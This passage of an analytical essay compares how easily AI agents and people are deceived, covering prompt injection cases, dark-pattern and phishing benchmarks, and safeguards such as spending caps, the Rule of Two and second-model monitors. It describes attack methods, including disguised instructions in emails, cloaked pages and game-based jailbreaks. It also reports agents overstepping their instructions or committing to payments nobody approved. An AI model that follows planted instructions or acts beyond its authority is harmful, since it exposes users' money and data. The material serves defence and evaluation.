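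Schneier and Raghavan find three layers of defence. Instinct lets people judge tone and motive from very little information and makes them careful about anything high-stakes or irreversible. Social learning adds memories of who has helped and who has cheated, and the workplace adds a third layer of training and procedures. Together, these give a worker a sense of what is normal in the job. The worker weighs what they see against who is asking and what the role permits, and the balance shifts with the situation. A rule may outweigh an angry customer's demand, while an order from the boss may outweigh the rule. People also stop working on autopilot and think again when something feels off, which Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex".

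Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models flatten all this context into similarities between pieces of text. A chatbot will correctly answer that a fast-food worker should not give a customer all the money, but it can't tell whether it is really running a drive-through or only working through a hypothetical case. They say training makes this worse, because developers reward models for pleasing the user and for giving an answer rather than admitting ignorance, and train them for the average case although security depends on the rare one. When unsure, a model makes the decision itself instead of asking the boss, as a worker would. Schneier and Raghavan mention a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that a person would have laughed at.

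They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and regularly fall for flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency that wouldn't fool a third-grader. They give no measured rates for models or people, so this is an informed judgement rather than a finding. The claim about false urgency is also doubtful, because it fools adults often enough that The Decoder lists time pressure among the human weaknesses that phishing exploits.

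Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe a counterexample. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and, over long calls, persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. These managers presumably had instincts, colleagues and a rulebook, but they still obeyed him. The same story worked on more than one manager, which is slight evidence against the idea that only models share weaknesses.

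The caller also had to keep up his deception live, one restaurant at a time. Schneier and Raghavan observe that successful scams are often slow because the con artist has to wear down the victim's sense of the situation. This supports a narrower claim than "far more gullible": a skilled liar can talk people into terrible things but usually needs time and a story to do it, while a single sentence may be enough to manipulate an agent.

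Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI mistakes are much harder to predict than human ones. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long, and surgical staff write on the limb that needs the operation because they know which mistakes to expect. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of the best ways to get a model to break its rules are old human tricks, such as pretending to be someone else. Others would never work on a person, such as spelling out a forbidden question in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters).

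Two more examples fit the second description. *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers* (Harper, 2026) reports that researchers got AI browsers to leak data by giving them a game the browsers could win only by breaking their own safety rules. Kellogg, in *Application Phishing*, imagines a caller who asks IT support to change the chief executive's password. When the employee refuses, the caller asks them to pretend to be a server in a burger bar, where the hamburger is the password, and then orders a change to the hamburger. An employee would be on guard by then, but Kellogg argues that a model never becomes suspicious of repeated attempts.

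Some attacks never reach people, so there can be no human failure rate to use as a benchmark for AI agents. *AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes websites that detect when a visitor is an AI agent and send it a different page containing instructions. A user who opens the same address to check will find nothing wrong.

The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading for a more general reason. Phishing exploits inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, the missing boundary between instructions and data that the NCSC also stresses. People can learn to be careful, but only the developer can repair the model, so The Decoder argues that OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users. That is a reasonable complaint about who should fix the problem, but it weakens the director's argument less, because the £10,000 is lost whether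 the thief exploited a clerk's trust or a model's architecture.

### If models stop falling for crude tricks

The usual answer to the drive-through example is that it is out of date. OpenAI reports that early models often obeyed a plain instruction added to a Wikipedia article, and that smarter models do so less. IronCore Labs tried to extract private information from an agent with direct attacks by email, and failed. Attackers have adapted by borrowing from social engineering. OpenAI reproduces an email from 2025 that refers to "restructuring materials" from last Thursday's meeting, lists dull tasks for the human resources department, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the email worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about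 a new employee, and a busy person in human resources might have complied as well.

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, although it adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. A commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay wrote that the more human models become, the easier it will be to talk one into resetting a password for somebody who claims to have lost theirs and to have a report due too soon to wait for the IT department to open in the morning.

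If both are right, the drive-through objection will fade and the comparison with people will become more apt. The other objections would survive, since an agent that falls only for sophisticated lies still has millions of copies and access to somebody's accounts. But greater intelligence may not make models more resistant. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to injection (the score had a correlation of −0.31 with the attack success rate, which could easily be chance). The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. Those models are now about a year old, but the fake games that Harper described fooled AI browsers as recently as July 2026.

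Schneier and Raghavan's claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could collect the injections that work on current agents, make any hidden text visible, and show them to people doing the same job. The claim holds for this generation of models if nearly everyone dismisses the injections, and fails, at least for attacks people can see, if people comply about as often as the agents do. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether agents are becoming safer.

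## The case for copying the safeguards placed around people instead of their error rate

Those who take a middle position would limit AI agents the way employers limit their staff, instead of comparing error rates. They expect both Daniel and the agent to fail occasionally, and they decide in advance how much a thief can get when that happens.

### Three parties at a customer-service desk

Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu of OpenAI gave a detailed account of this position in March 2026, comparing an AI agent to a customer-service worker. The employer trusts the worker to hand out refunds and gift cards for the right reasons. Customers supply much of what the worker knows about each case, and some lie or make threats. The worker has rules to follow, but the employer expects some lies to succeed anyway. Ordinary software therefore limits how much a customer can get back and flags emails that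 look like phishing.

Shadwell and Spânu doubt that filters can do this job. Many companies recommend an "AI firewall", a program that sorts incoming text into attacks and harmless content before the agent reads it. Shadwell and Spânu write that such programs usually miss a well-developed attack, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the program often lacks the context to do so. Other defences have also done badly. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. By revising their attacks as they went, the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

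Shadwell and Spânu advise developers to ask what controls a human worker should have in a similar situation, and to build those. They expect the most intelligent models to eventually resist social engineering better than people. The advice would still hold, because many developers will have to use a model that attackers can fool.

### A refund agent with and without a cap

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent grant refunds by itself (the figures are invented). Thieves send 1,000 false claims a month for an average of £600 each, and the agent approves 5% of them. The shop loses 1,000 × 0.05 × £600, or £30,000 a month.

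The shop then sets its payment software to reject any refund above £50 unless an employee approves it. If the thieves adapt by claiming £50 each time, the agent is still fooled 50 times, but the shop now loses only £2,500. Buying a model that was fooled half as often, without adding the cap, would have left the loss at £15,000.

The cap also creates work. If the shop receives 4,000 honest claims a month and one in ten is for more than £50, employees have to look at 400 claims that the agent could have settled. At six minutes each, that takes 40 hours a month. A cap of £100 would leave them fewer claims to check but double the most a thief could get from each successful lie.

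A cap designed for a person may also be too loose for an agent. A £50 limit protects a shop from a gullible clerk partly because one clerk can handle only so many claims a day. A thief who finds a message that fools the agent 60 times in 100 can send it 1,000 times and collect 600 × £50, which is £30,000 again. The shop therefore also needs a daily limit on total refunds across all copies of the agent. If honest small refunds normally come to £2,400 a day, the software could stop automatic refunds at £3,000 until an employee investigates. On a normal day, thieves could then take about £600 before the refunds stopped.

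### When the thief wants data

Losses of private data are harder to cap than losses of money, since a single message can give away everything worth stealing. Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to make it send private information from a conversation to a stranger. Most of these fail because the model refuses. For the rest, Shadwell and Spânu use a method from older software security called source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending a message. An attacker needs both, so a developer can look for places where a source connects to a sink and put a check between them.

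One such check in ChatGPT, Safe Url, looks for data about to be sent to a third party. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how it guards against the trick behind the GitLab leak, in which stolen data left inside a web address. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled by a program that has no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it probably contains nothing private, and the agent may open it. Otherwise the agent must try something else, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address. The check covers only leaks through the address itself, so the page may still be false or contain planted instructions.

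Safe Url also shows a weakness in the advice to copy human controls. Hardly any employers worry that an honest clerk will leak a tenant's date of birth by opening a web address that contains it. The check comes from studying how agents leak data, and a developer who asked only what controls a person should have would probably not have thought of it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other writers have turned the pairing of source and sink into simple rules about which powers an agent may combine. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives that name to the three conditions behind the GitLab leak: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Companies that sell agents have usually responded to reported leaks by closing the route the data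 took. They can't do that for users who connect tools from several sources themselves, so he advises those users to avoid combining all three conditions.

Willison's rule covers only the theft of data. It would not have stopped the garden centre's newsletter from adding a bulb sale to Marta's calendar, because no information left her account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case as well. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

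- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something outside the conversation, or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The housing association's agent has to read strangers' emails and see the accounts, so it would have to give up the third property and only propose changes to bank details.

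Willison welcomed the rule but found a gap in it. Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it could read untrusted text and change things but had no access to private data, yet such an agent may still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without that property could act only somewhere harmless, such as a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

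Accountants have long used a control similar to the Rule of Two. In many firms, the employee who adds a supplier to the system may not also approve payments to that supplier. But employers still let a clerk write to other people after reading a stranger's email. The Rule of Two is stricter because an agent that has read hostile text may follow the attacker's instructions from then on.

Current products apply such limits in several ways. ChatGPT Atlas users can run the agent logged out, without access to their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents Lockdown Mode as an option for people with higher security needs. It mainly restricts how data can leave, and ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI relies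 on user approval for purchases. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November that every payment by an agent would require a security check. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that the user sees the items, the total and the card before approving the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

### Which safeguards carry over from staff to agents

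Employers protect themselves against staff being deceived with spending caps, second approvals, training, escalation and, as a last resort, the threat of dismissal or prosecution. Some of these safeguards transfer to AI agents much better than others.

Spending caps transfer best, and may work better on agents than on people. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a payment token, a digital stand-in for the user's card, with a maximum amount and an expiry date. No planted instruction can raise the maximum, because the model doesn't control it. In ChatGPT Wallet, the agent never has the card details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them, whereas a human assistant who shops with the boss's card can read out the number. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that users would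 be able to set spending caps, limit which merchants an agent could buy from, and choose when it needed their approval.

The second approval required of people can also be copied for AI agents, as long as the approver reads the request. For small actions that nobody wants to review one by one, Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Planted text could fool both models if both read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model therefore sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the web pages the agent has read or its explanations of what it is doing. A manager who sees the payment slip but never speaks to the caller has a similar advantage. The check still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, although these involved overeager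 agents rather than attackers.

An AI agent needs a substitute for staff training, and the employer usually can't provide it. The association can send Daniel on a course about invoice fraud, but only a model's developer can train it against newly discovered attacks, as OpenAI did for the Atlas agent in December 2025. The association has to wait for the update and has little say in what it covers.

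Escalation means that a worker asks a superior about anything unusual. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, shows why this is hard to copy. In its example, the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse while invoices are being processed. An employee would see that renewing it means signing a contract, and would ask. Conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. An agent might decide that renewal helps with the invoices and try to pay, even though nobody has attacked it. The supplier and the amount might both already be approved, so a spending cap wouldn't help. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment, which means software outside the model has to detect when approval is needed. Claude Code has a cruder version, in which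 auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Dismissal works only in part as a safeguard for agents. An employer can shut an agent down faster than it can dismiss a clerk, but OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate operations. A stopped agent may have passed on a credential that still works, and cancelling a credential doesn't halt a task already under way. OpenAI also advises companies to give agents their own identities rather than treat them as staff. If the association's agent logged in as Daniel, nobody could lock it out without locking him out too. A new copy of the same model would also fall for the same message, whereas Daniel's successor would have different weaknesses.

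Prosecution has no counterpart, because nobody can fine or imprison a model. Willison made this point about OpenAI's hope that users will trust its agent like a security-aware colleague. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust. The company that deployed the agent is still responsible for what the agent does, but that puts pressure on the company rather than the agent. This matters less for prompt injection than it first seems, because the threat of prison mainly deters employees who steal, and a clerk who pays a forged invoice in good faith isn't stealing. But having something to lose may also lead a clerk to check an odd request twice, and agents lack that milder pressure.

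### Lost usefulness and unread approvals

The safest settings remove much of what makes an agent useful. Lockdown Mode limits or turns off live web access, agent mode, live connections to other services, file downloads and Deep Research. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Meta concedes that the Rule of Two will fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI also warns that controls that get in the way may push employees towards tools that nobody supervises.

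Commercial pressure also works against the limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected people to approve most agent purchases "at first". OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The fingerprint check may therefore not stay mandatory for every purchase.

A more serious difficulty is that people approve almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had turned the checks off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands,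 while auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

Approval seems to work better when the software asks for it rarely and about something that matters. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is longer and invites changes for many reasons, but the gap suggests that people do read some of what they approve. OpenAI designed Safe Url to open known addresses without asking because frequent false alarms can teach people to click through warnings. In the refund example, an employee who sees 400 large claims a month may catch the false ones. If the shop lowered its cap to £5, the same employee would face thousands of claims and might soon approve them all.

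Even with limits that work, the shop still has to decide how much fraud to accept. Its £50 cap reduces the monthly loss from £30,000 to £2,500, but the comparison with customer-service workers does not show that £2,500 is low enough. The agent's error rate also still matters, because under the same cap, an agent that approved 20 of every 100 false claims would cost the shop £10,000 a month.

For some jobs, the shop can avoid the question by looking at the worst case. OpenAI suggests that companies work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can cause before someone or something else has to make a decision. With the daily limit in place, that is roughly £600 on a normal day, and a shop that can afford to lose £600 may not need to know how easily its agent can be manipulated. The maximum is much worse for an agent that can read every tenant's file and send email,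 because one successful injection could irreversibly disclose all the files. If the association won't remove either power, it has to decide how much risk of that disclosure it would accept.

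## Tests that put people and agents in front of the same deceptions

If the housing association won't take away either of its agent's powers, it needs to know how often a thief would fool the agent and how often the same thief would fool Daniel. The fair test is a matched comparison, in which people and agents face the same deception in the same role with the same information. Three research groups came close to this in 2025, but they tested dark patterns rather than fraudulent invoices or planted instructions. Dark patterns suit a matched comparison because a researcher can show a person and an agent the same web page and record what each clicks.

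One research group found no detectable difference between people and agents, while another found that agents fell for dark patterns about twice as often as people did.

### A tie on live shopping sites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) altered real shopping sites while people and agents were using them. A browser extension detected particular pages, such as an eBay product page, and added a dark pattern to each, such as a pre-ticked box for a protection plan. A language model drafted the code for each addition, and at least one researcher checked that it looked and worked like part of the site. The benchmark has 123 of these additions on 55 sites, and 313 shopping tasks that involve visiting the altered pages.

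The 29 human participants had a median age of 25 and shopped online at least once a week. Each worked through 10 to 20 tasks on a laptop in a university meeting room. The researchers told them only that it was a simulated shopping experiment. Afterwards, 25 said they had believed the pop-ups and protection plans came from the websites, which makes the results more credible.

Five agents attempted the same tasks. Three ran on Browser Use, open-source software that lets a language model operate a browser, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. The other two were OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Anthropic's Computer Use. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns. The GPT-5 agent avoided 68.3%, and the other four avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

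Results differed more between types of dark pattern than the averages suggest. The table shows the share of dark patterns that people and agents avoided in the five categories that caused the most trouble. People and every agent avoided more than 80% in the other four categories, which were guilt-inducing wording, fake popularity claims, misleading visual emphasis and seemingly compulsory steps.

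| Dark pattern | People | Browser Use agents | Agents that see only screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| Disguised advert | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |

The software around the model probably explains much of the difference on adverts. Browser Use gives the model a screenshot and a list of the page's elements, so a faint close button in the corner of a pop-up is easy to find. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had only the screenshot and sometimes missed the button, as people did. The list seems to have made disguised adverts harder to avoid, because Browser Use sometimes marked out a fake checkout button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. As a result, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 47% of disguised adverts in Browser Use but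 84% in Anthropic's own software.

People did better than every agent on preselected options and hidden information, but with only about 35 tasks per category, the gaps were not statistically significant for any single agent. If the gaps are real, a pass mark based on the average would miss them. The GPT-5 agent would pass even though it overlooked hidden information 91% of the time, compared with 82% for people.

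Two scoring rules also affect what the tie means. In the hidden-information tasks, participants failed if they never clicked a line such as "See extra fee", so a shopper who didn't care about the fee counted as a victim. OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for permission, and another language model automatically answered "yes". A real user might have said no, so the test disabled one of that agent's safeguards.

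Guo and colleagues write that agents can now match people at avoiding dark patterns, but that the performance of both is "far from ideal". An agent that matches these shoppers still falls for nearly one dark pattern in three.

### Twice the human rate on DECEPTICON

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks and found a large gap between agents and people. One hundred tasks used saved copies of real web pages that contained dark patterns, and the other 600 used websites generated by language models. A typical task was to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a shop that had already ticked the box for premium shipping.

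The researchers recruited 200 paid participants through the website Prolific, gave them the same instructions as the agents, and did not warn them about dark patterns. Across 1,600 tasks, the participants fell for 31.0% of the dark patterns on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real pages. The six main agents fell for 59.6% to 78.5% on the generated sites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real pages. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so they could use the sites.

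The gap between people and agents was widest for social proof, claims about what other customers are doing, such as how many are looking at the same item. People fell for 17.7% of these tricks, and agents for 60% to 94%. Agents also did badly on obstruction, where the site makes an option hard to reach, for example by hiding how to cancel a subscription. People fell for 44% of these and agents for 86% to 100%. But when a site slipped something into the order, people fell for it 54.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, at 50%.

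More capable models fell for more of the dark patterns. In the Qwen2.5-VL family of open models, the smallest fell for 44% and the largest for 74%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for about 38% when allowed only a little reasoning before each action, and 71% when allowed much more. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that "Air Fryer B" would soon be gone forever. With little reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might signal a worthwhile product and bought Air Fryer B.

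Some of the apparent resistance of weak models is probably incompetence. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of the tasks, and an agent that fails before reaching the checkout never encounters the pre-ticked box.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

People fell for almost the same share of dark patterns in both studies, 32.5% in SusBench and 31.0% to 33.4% in DECEPTICON, although one sample came from around a university and the other from an online platform. The disagreement between the studies is therefore in their results for agents.

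The way Cuvin and colleagues made their generated tasks may have raised the failure rate of agents without doing the same to people. One language model built a website, another added a dark pattern, and an agent then attempted the task. The system could use a record of that attempt to make the trick harder, which risked tailoring it to the agent's weaknesses. The researchers ran this process only once to limit that risk. Human reviewers then discarded almost 70% of the results because the trick didn't work, nobody could complete the task, or the result duplicated another.

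The saved copies of real pages are better evidence than the generated tasks, because their designers built them to mislead people and nobody had made them harder for agents. On these pages, agents fell for dark patterns roughly twice as often as people did. The gap is nearly as large without the generated tasks, so the way the researchers generated them can't explain it.

Differences in agent software explain some of the gap between DECEPTICON and SusBench. Four of the six main agents in DECEPTICON used a simple program adapted from earlier research, and the one that used Browser Use did best. In an appendix, Cuvin and colleagues also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents, both of which appear in SusBench, on 60 tasks. Anthropic's agent fell for 46.6% of the dark patterns, compared with 37.6% in SusBench, and OpenAI's fell for 41.7%, compared with 36.3%. For these two agents, the benchmarks'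 results are much closer than their headline figures.

Failed runs can lower the rate at which agents appear to be deceived, because an agent that gives up early can't buy unwanted insurance. In the appendix, 28% of the runs by Anthropic's agent and 38% of those by OpenAI's failed outright. Without those runs, the two agents' rates could be as high as 64% and 68%. SusBench excluded runs in which an agent never responded to the dark pattern, while DECEPTICON counted every run. Counting every run makes agents look more resistant, so it can't be the reason they did worse in DECEPTICON.

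The tasks probably account for much of the remaining difference. Guo and colleagues wrote precise instructions, such as finding a particular Corsair power supply and putting it in the basket. The dark pattern was usually an extra that the agent could ignore. Some DECEPTICON instructions, such as the request for the best air fryer, left the choice to the agent, and the trick then gave it a reason to choose one product over another. An agent that has to work out what "best" means may treat a seller's claim as evidence.

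The results for popularity claims fit this explanation. Every agent in SusBench avoided at least 92% of these claims, which typically promoted a free trial that the user hadn't asked for. Agents in DECEPTICON fell for most popularity claims, while people resisted them in both studies. So the gap between people and these agents most plausibly lies in open-ended choices where the seller provides the information. DECEPTICON's agents did worst on obstruction, a category that SusBench didn't test.

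For the housing association, the answer may therefore depend on the job. An instruction to pay a particular invoice resembles the tasks in SusBench, where the agents roughly matched people. A request to find a reliable boiler engineer at a good price is closer to the air fryer example, so the association would have more reason to prefer Daniel for it.

Neither human sample represents the public. The participants in SusBench were young, well educated and used to shopping online, and those in DECEPTICON had experience using websites. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated people were more likely to fall for dark patterns, so both baselines may be too strict for an agent serving those people.

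### People alone and people watching an agent

Many companies rely on a person to supervise the agent, and one of the three studies also tested that arrangement. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites, each with a single dark pattern, and tried six agents on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all running in Browser Use, each fell for six of the 16. Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, fell for none, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

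The researchers then recruited 22 people, who each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could move a result by nine percentage points. People working alone avoided 72% of the dark patterns on average. They did worst with hidden information, which 20% avoided, and with a request for unnecessary personal data, which 25% avoided. The agents in Browser Use had trouble with the same two patterns.

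When a site slipped an extra item into the basket, seven in ten people avoided paying for it, while all four agents in Browser Use failed to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate item and went to the checkout anyway. According to Tang and colleagues, agents tend to prioritize finishing the task over correcting a problem, whereas people fail mainly out of habit and haste.

With people supervising Operator, the average rose to 85%. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows that ten improved, four stayed at 100% and two got worse. The participants watched a recording of Operator rather than supervising it live. They could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed. Many avoided a dark pattern without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Ending the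 task keeps the user safe but leaves them without the item they wanted to buy.

Most of the failures under supervision happened where Operator had stopped to ask the user. On the 11 tasks that Operator had handled correctly by itself, supervised runs avoided the dark pattern 98% of the time on average. On the five where it had asked, the average was 54%. That is better than the 33% for people working alone on those five tasks, but supervisors still let the dark pattern through almost half the time. They did worst on a site that made registration look compulsory, where only 25% of them avoided the dark pattern, compared with 40% of the people who did the task themselves.

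Operator judged well when to ask, but it asked about things people are bad at noticing. This is a problem for the pass mark as well as for supervision. If the association requires the agent to refer doubtful cases to Daniel, the result will depend on how well he handles them.

Supervision also made people less observant. Asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, participants answered "no" 59% of the time after working alone and 66% of the time after supervising the agent. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Others had trouble following the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen at the same time, and 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent was doing something.

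### Newer models, tested without people

The models in these three studies are now more than a year old. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested whether agents using newer models still fall for manipulative designs. Neither included human participants, so they can't show whether agents do so more often than people.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents in nine mock marketplaces, where each task had exactly one best product for the user. In a neutral version of the marketplace, agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time. When the researchers switched on eight common sales techniques, including sponsored listings and fees that appear late in the purchase, the rate fell to 17.3%, even though every fact the user needed was still on the site.

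Stronger models did better here, the opposite of what Cuvin and colleagues found. In one of the marketplaces, with all the sales techniques turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with a lot. Earlier models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 never bought it with little reasoning. DECEPTICON therefore doesn't show that agents will become easier to manipulate as they improve.

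The progress has limits, though. Li and colleagues also built a shop with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of attempts when the shop was neutral, but in none of 50 attempts when the shop was designed to steer it. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. Few people would read 88 pages of results either, so this failure may be ordinary by human standards, but the test had no human baseline to check that against.

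*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested permissions instead of purchases. Agents had to choose how much access to give an app, such as one photo or all of them. When the page highlighted and preselected the broadest option, the three agents still completed 98% to 100% of their tasks, but they chose the right permission in only 12% to 40% of cases. GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the three, did best, at 40%. A user who checked only whether the agent had finished the task would have missed the wrong permissions.

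A preselected option was also among the hardest dark patterns for people and agents to avoid in SusBench. The human result from that study, 44%, and GPT-6 Luna's 40% can't be treated as another tie, because the shoppers were declining paid extras on real websites, while GPT-6 Luna was choosing permissions in a test application whose design pushed in two ways at once. For the same reason, the human rate of about a third can't serve as the baseline that Ersoy and colleagues lacked.

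### Phishing rates from separate tests

Phishing is closer to Daniel's job than shopping is, and many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) compares a human failure rate of roughly 9% to 20% in such tests, taken from earlier reports, with a rate of more than 97% for AI email agents under "adversarially optimized" instructions. At first glance, the two figures suggest that agents are at least five times as easy to fool.

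The 97% comes from a benchmark that Litvak published in March 2026, in which 11 models each judged 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of standing instructions from the developer. The figure is for one small model, GPT-4o-mini, when it was instructed to act as an executive assistant and prioritize avoiding delays. Litvak describes these instructions as "not an adversarial construction" but a natural default for a company that wants a productive assistant.

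Other instructions gave very different results. When told to put security first, GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails but blocked about 83% of the legitimate ones. When told to check whether the sender's web domain matched the links in the email, it let through 6.3% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. The same model can therefore look much worse than people, much better, or slightly better, depending on which result is chosen.

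None of the three would be a matched comparison. An employee in a phishing test receives the fake email among other messages during an ordinary working day and may never open it. The model received one email at a time and had to choose whether to proceed or block. Employees aren't asked to make that choice, and asking them would put them on their guard.

The emails weren't the same either. Litvak chose real malicious links that are hard to recognise, many of them on services that people and models tend to trust, such as Google Docs, and had a language model write convincing messages around them. Employees might have done worse than 20% on those emails. The human figure also leaves out the opposite mistake, which is treating legitimate emails as malicious. A clerk who never clicked on anything would get a perfect score in a phishing test but couldn't do the job of paying a housing association's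 builders.

For the same reason, the association shouldn't choose an agent by its phishing rate alone. With security-first instructions, the 11 models let through an average of 7% of phishing emails and blocked an average of 57% of legitimate ones. If Daniel ignored more than half of his genuine invoices, the builders would soon complain that they hadn't been paid.

The benchmark suggests that susceptibility is easier to change in agents than in people, a difference that doesn't depend on comparing their failure rates. Litvak cites a trial by Rozema and Davis (2025) with 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive training produced a statistically significant fall in clicks on phishing links. In the benchmark, changing the instructions moved GPT-4o-mini from failing almost always to failing almost never. An agent's failure rate therefore depends partly on instructions chosen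 by whoever deploys or develops it, and a test result for GPT-4o-mini is hard to interpret without the instructions used in the test.

This helps only until attackers learn the instructions. For 73 of the phishing emails, the attacker used the same domain for the sender's address and the link. The share that GPT-4o-mini caught fell from 93.7% to 30.1%. In another test, the instruction to compare domains led the model to block 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked to another company's site, as a Zoom invitation does. An association that used these instructions would have to test them on its own suppliers' emails before trusting either error rate.

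### Dark patterns as a stand-in for prompt injection

None of these comparisons tested prompt injection. Litvak's emails were ordinary phishing, written to deceive people, and the other studies used sales tricks. An agent that leaves an insurance box ticked is still carrying out its user's task, only badly, whereas one that obeys a planted instruction may drop the task and send the user's files to a stranger. To resist dark patterns, an agent has to notice what a page is doing and weigh it against what the user wants, but to resist injection it has to recognise that it shouldn't take orders from the page.

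The measured success rates of prompt injections and dark patterns against AI also differ too much for one to stand in for the other. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, no more than 8.5% of injection attempts succeeded against any one model. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted instructions. Many were meant to do something milder than theft, such as improve somebody's reputation or keep AI programs away from a site's content. Smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, and less often when given it with its structure intact. By contrast, the agents in SusBench and DECEPTICON fell for between a third and four fifths of the dark patterns.

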